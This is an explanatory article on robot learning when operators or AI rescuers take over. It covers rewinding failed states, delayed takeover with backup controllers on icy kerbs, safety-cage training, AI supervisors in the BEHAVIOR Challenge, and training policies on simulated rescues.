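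Real robots can't reload a saved state. Some can retrace their movements, but that doesn't repair objects that have been damaged, such as broken eggs. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that rewinds a robot out of states it can't recover from, which makes people's corrections more useful. The robot's success rate improved noticeably less without rewinding.

### Taking over later

The operator can also give the robot practice during ordinary deliveries by waiting longer before stepping in. With *delayed takeover*, the company sets a risk limit, and the operator takes control only when the robot reaches it. Until then, a simple onboard backup controller must always be able to bring the robot to safety, for example by stopping it.

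That guarantee depends on the conditions. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can stop in about 0.2 metres if it brakes at 5 m/s², but it needs about 1.1 metres on ice that allows only 1 m/s². A backup controller that assumes dry ground would brake too late on ice. Once a wheel is over the edge, stopping may not help, so the company should start with kerbs where a fall would be harmless.

The table shows the effect of lowering the takeover rate from 95% to 80% over 200 icy kerbs. It assumes that the robot fails 60% of the time, that every failure leaves it tilted, and that the operator takes over from tilted robots at the same rate.

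| Over 200 icy kerbs | 95% takeover | 80% takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided attempts at the kerb | 10 | 40 |
| Failures | 6 | 24 |
| 95% interval for the failure rate | 26% to 88% | 43% to 75% |
| Unaided attempts to escape the tilt | 0.3 | 4.8 |

Practice and failures at the kerb both increase fourfold. Practice at escaping the tilt increases 16-fold, because the robot tilts more often and the operator more often lets it try to escape. If all 6 of the original failures did harm, the backup controller would have to make 18 of the 24 failures harmless to keep harmful failures at 6. The intervals also assume that the operator holds back at random, which isn't true with a risk limit.

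No published study seems to delay takeovers until risk reaches a set limit and measure what the system learns. In *Res-HIL* (2026), operators took over from a robot when its movement was likely to cause failure, damage or an unrecoverable departure from the task. They returned control once the robot could recover, but this rule relies on the operator's judgement.

Some evidence suggests that a system can train with a backup controller without becoming dependent on it. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, simple safety rules overrode a simulated car's dangerous decisions while it learned. With the rules switched off, the car stayed at least 1.69 seconds behind the vehicle ahead in a dangerous test, compared with 1.53 seconds for a car trained without them. The rules made a larger difference to a smaller network, which avoided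 collisions when trained with them but crashed in every test scenario when trained without them. These results are more encouraging than those of the earlier experiment with drones and a safety filter.

A simulated overseer would make delayed takeover easier to study. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) replaced the human with a trained driving program that intervened according to a set threshold, and tested the learner without the program's help. Repeating this with several thresholds would show how much practice a delay adds and how much it improves unaided driving.

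### Letting another AI do the rescuing

An AI rescuer might cost less than a human one, but if it takes over in the same situations, the robot misses the same practice.

Larchenko and colleagues tried such a system in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Their learned policy controlled the robot while an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, watched the camera images. If the robot made no progress, for example because it kept missing the same grasp, Sol described a recovery and a second model, GPT-6 Astra, took control. Astra could intervene up to three times per run, each time returning control to the policy within 30 seconds of simulated time.

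The team could not attribute any gain to these interventions. On one task, two supervised runs scored 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone, but Astra never acted in one of them. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, all eight supervised runs scored zero, the same as the policy alone. After a rescue, control went back to a policy that couldn't do the precise step required. The tests were too small to rule out a benefit, and the policy didn't train on the rescues.

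The team then let Astra practise on training versions of the tasks. Astra saved the scene just before a difficult part, tried it, checked the result, and restored the scene to try again. Its network didn't change, but it kept its notes and the record of its attempts. Astra then controlled the robot for entire runs of 14 tasks and scored 0.639 on average, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy, though the team had chosen tasks on which the policy was weak. The team doesn't report a score for Astra without practice, so we can't tell how much the practice helped.

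This design only moves the gap to the point where the learned policy takes over from Astra, which happens if Astra's connection fails or the run becomes too expensive. The policy is no better at the 14 tasks, and it would have to continue from whatever state Astra had left, much like the delivery robot that loses its operator at an icy kerb. Astra was also about 17 times slower than real time. The simulation paused while it worked out what to do, which would be impossible with a real robot tipping over a kerb.

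Training on rescues can shrink the gap. In *SimPT*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) let simulated robot arms fail without interruption. After each failure, a program went back to a saved moment late in the run and tried to finish the task from there, moving to earlier moments if it couldn't. The researchers trained the policy on the successful rescues and then tested it without the program. Average success across seven tasks rose from 67% to 82% when the policy copied the rescues. Three methods that also used the failed runs reached 63%, 72% and 76.5%. The study did not compare this training with an equal amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations, so the rescues may not explain the whole gain.

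The rescue program could read the simulator's exact state, including object positions. An AI rescuer for the delivery robot would have to judge the ice from camera images, as the robot does. If both had learned from recordings in which robots rarely tilt, they might both fail when the robot tilted.
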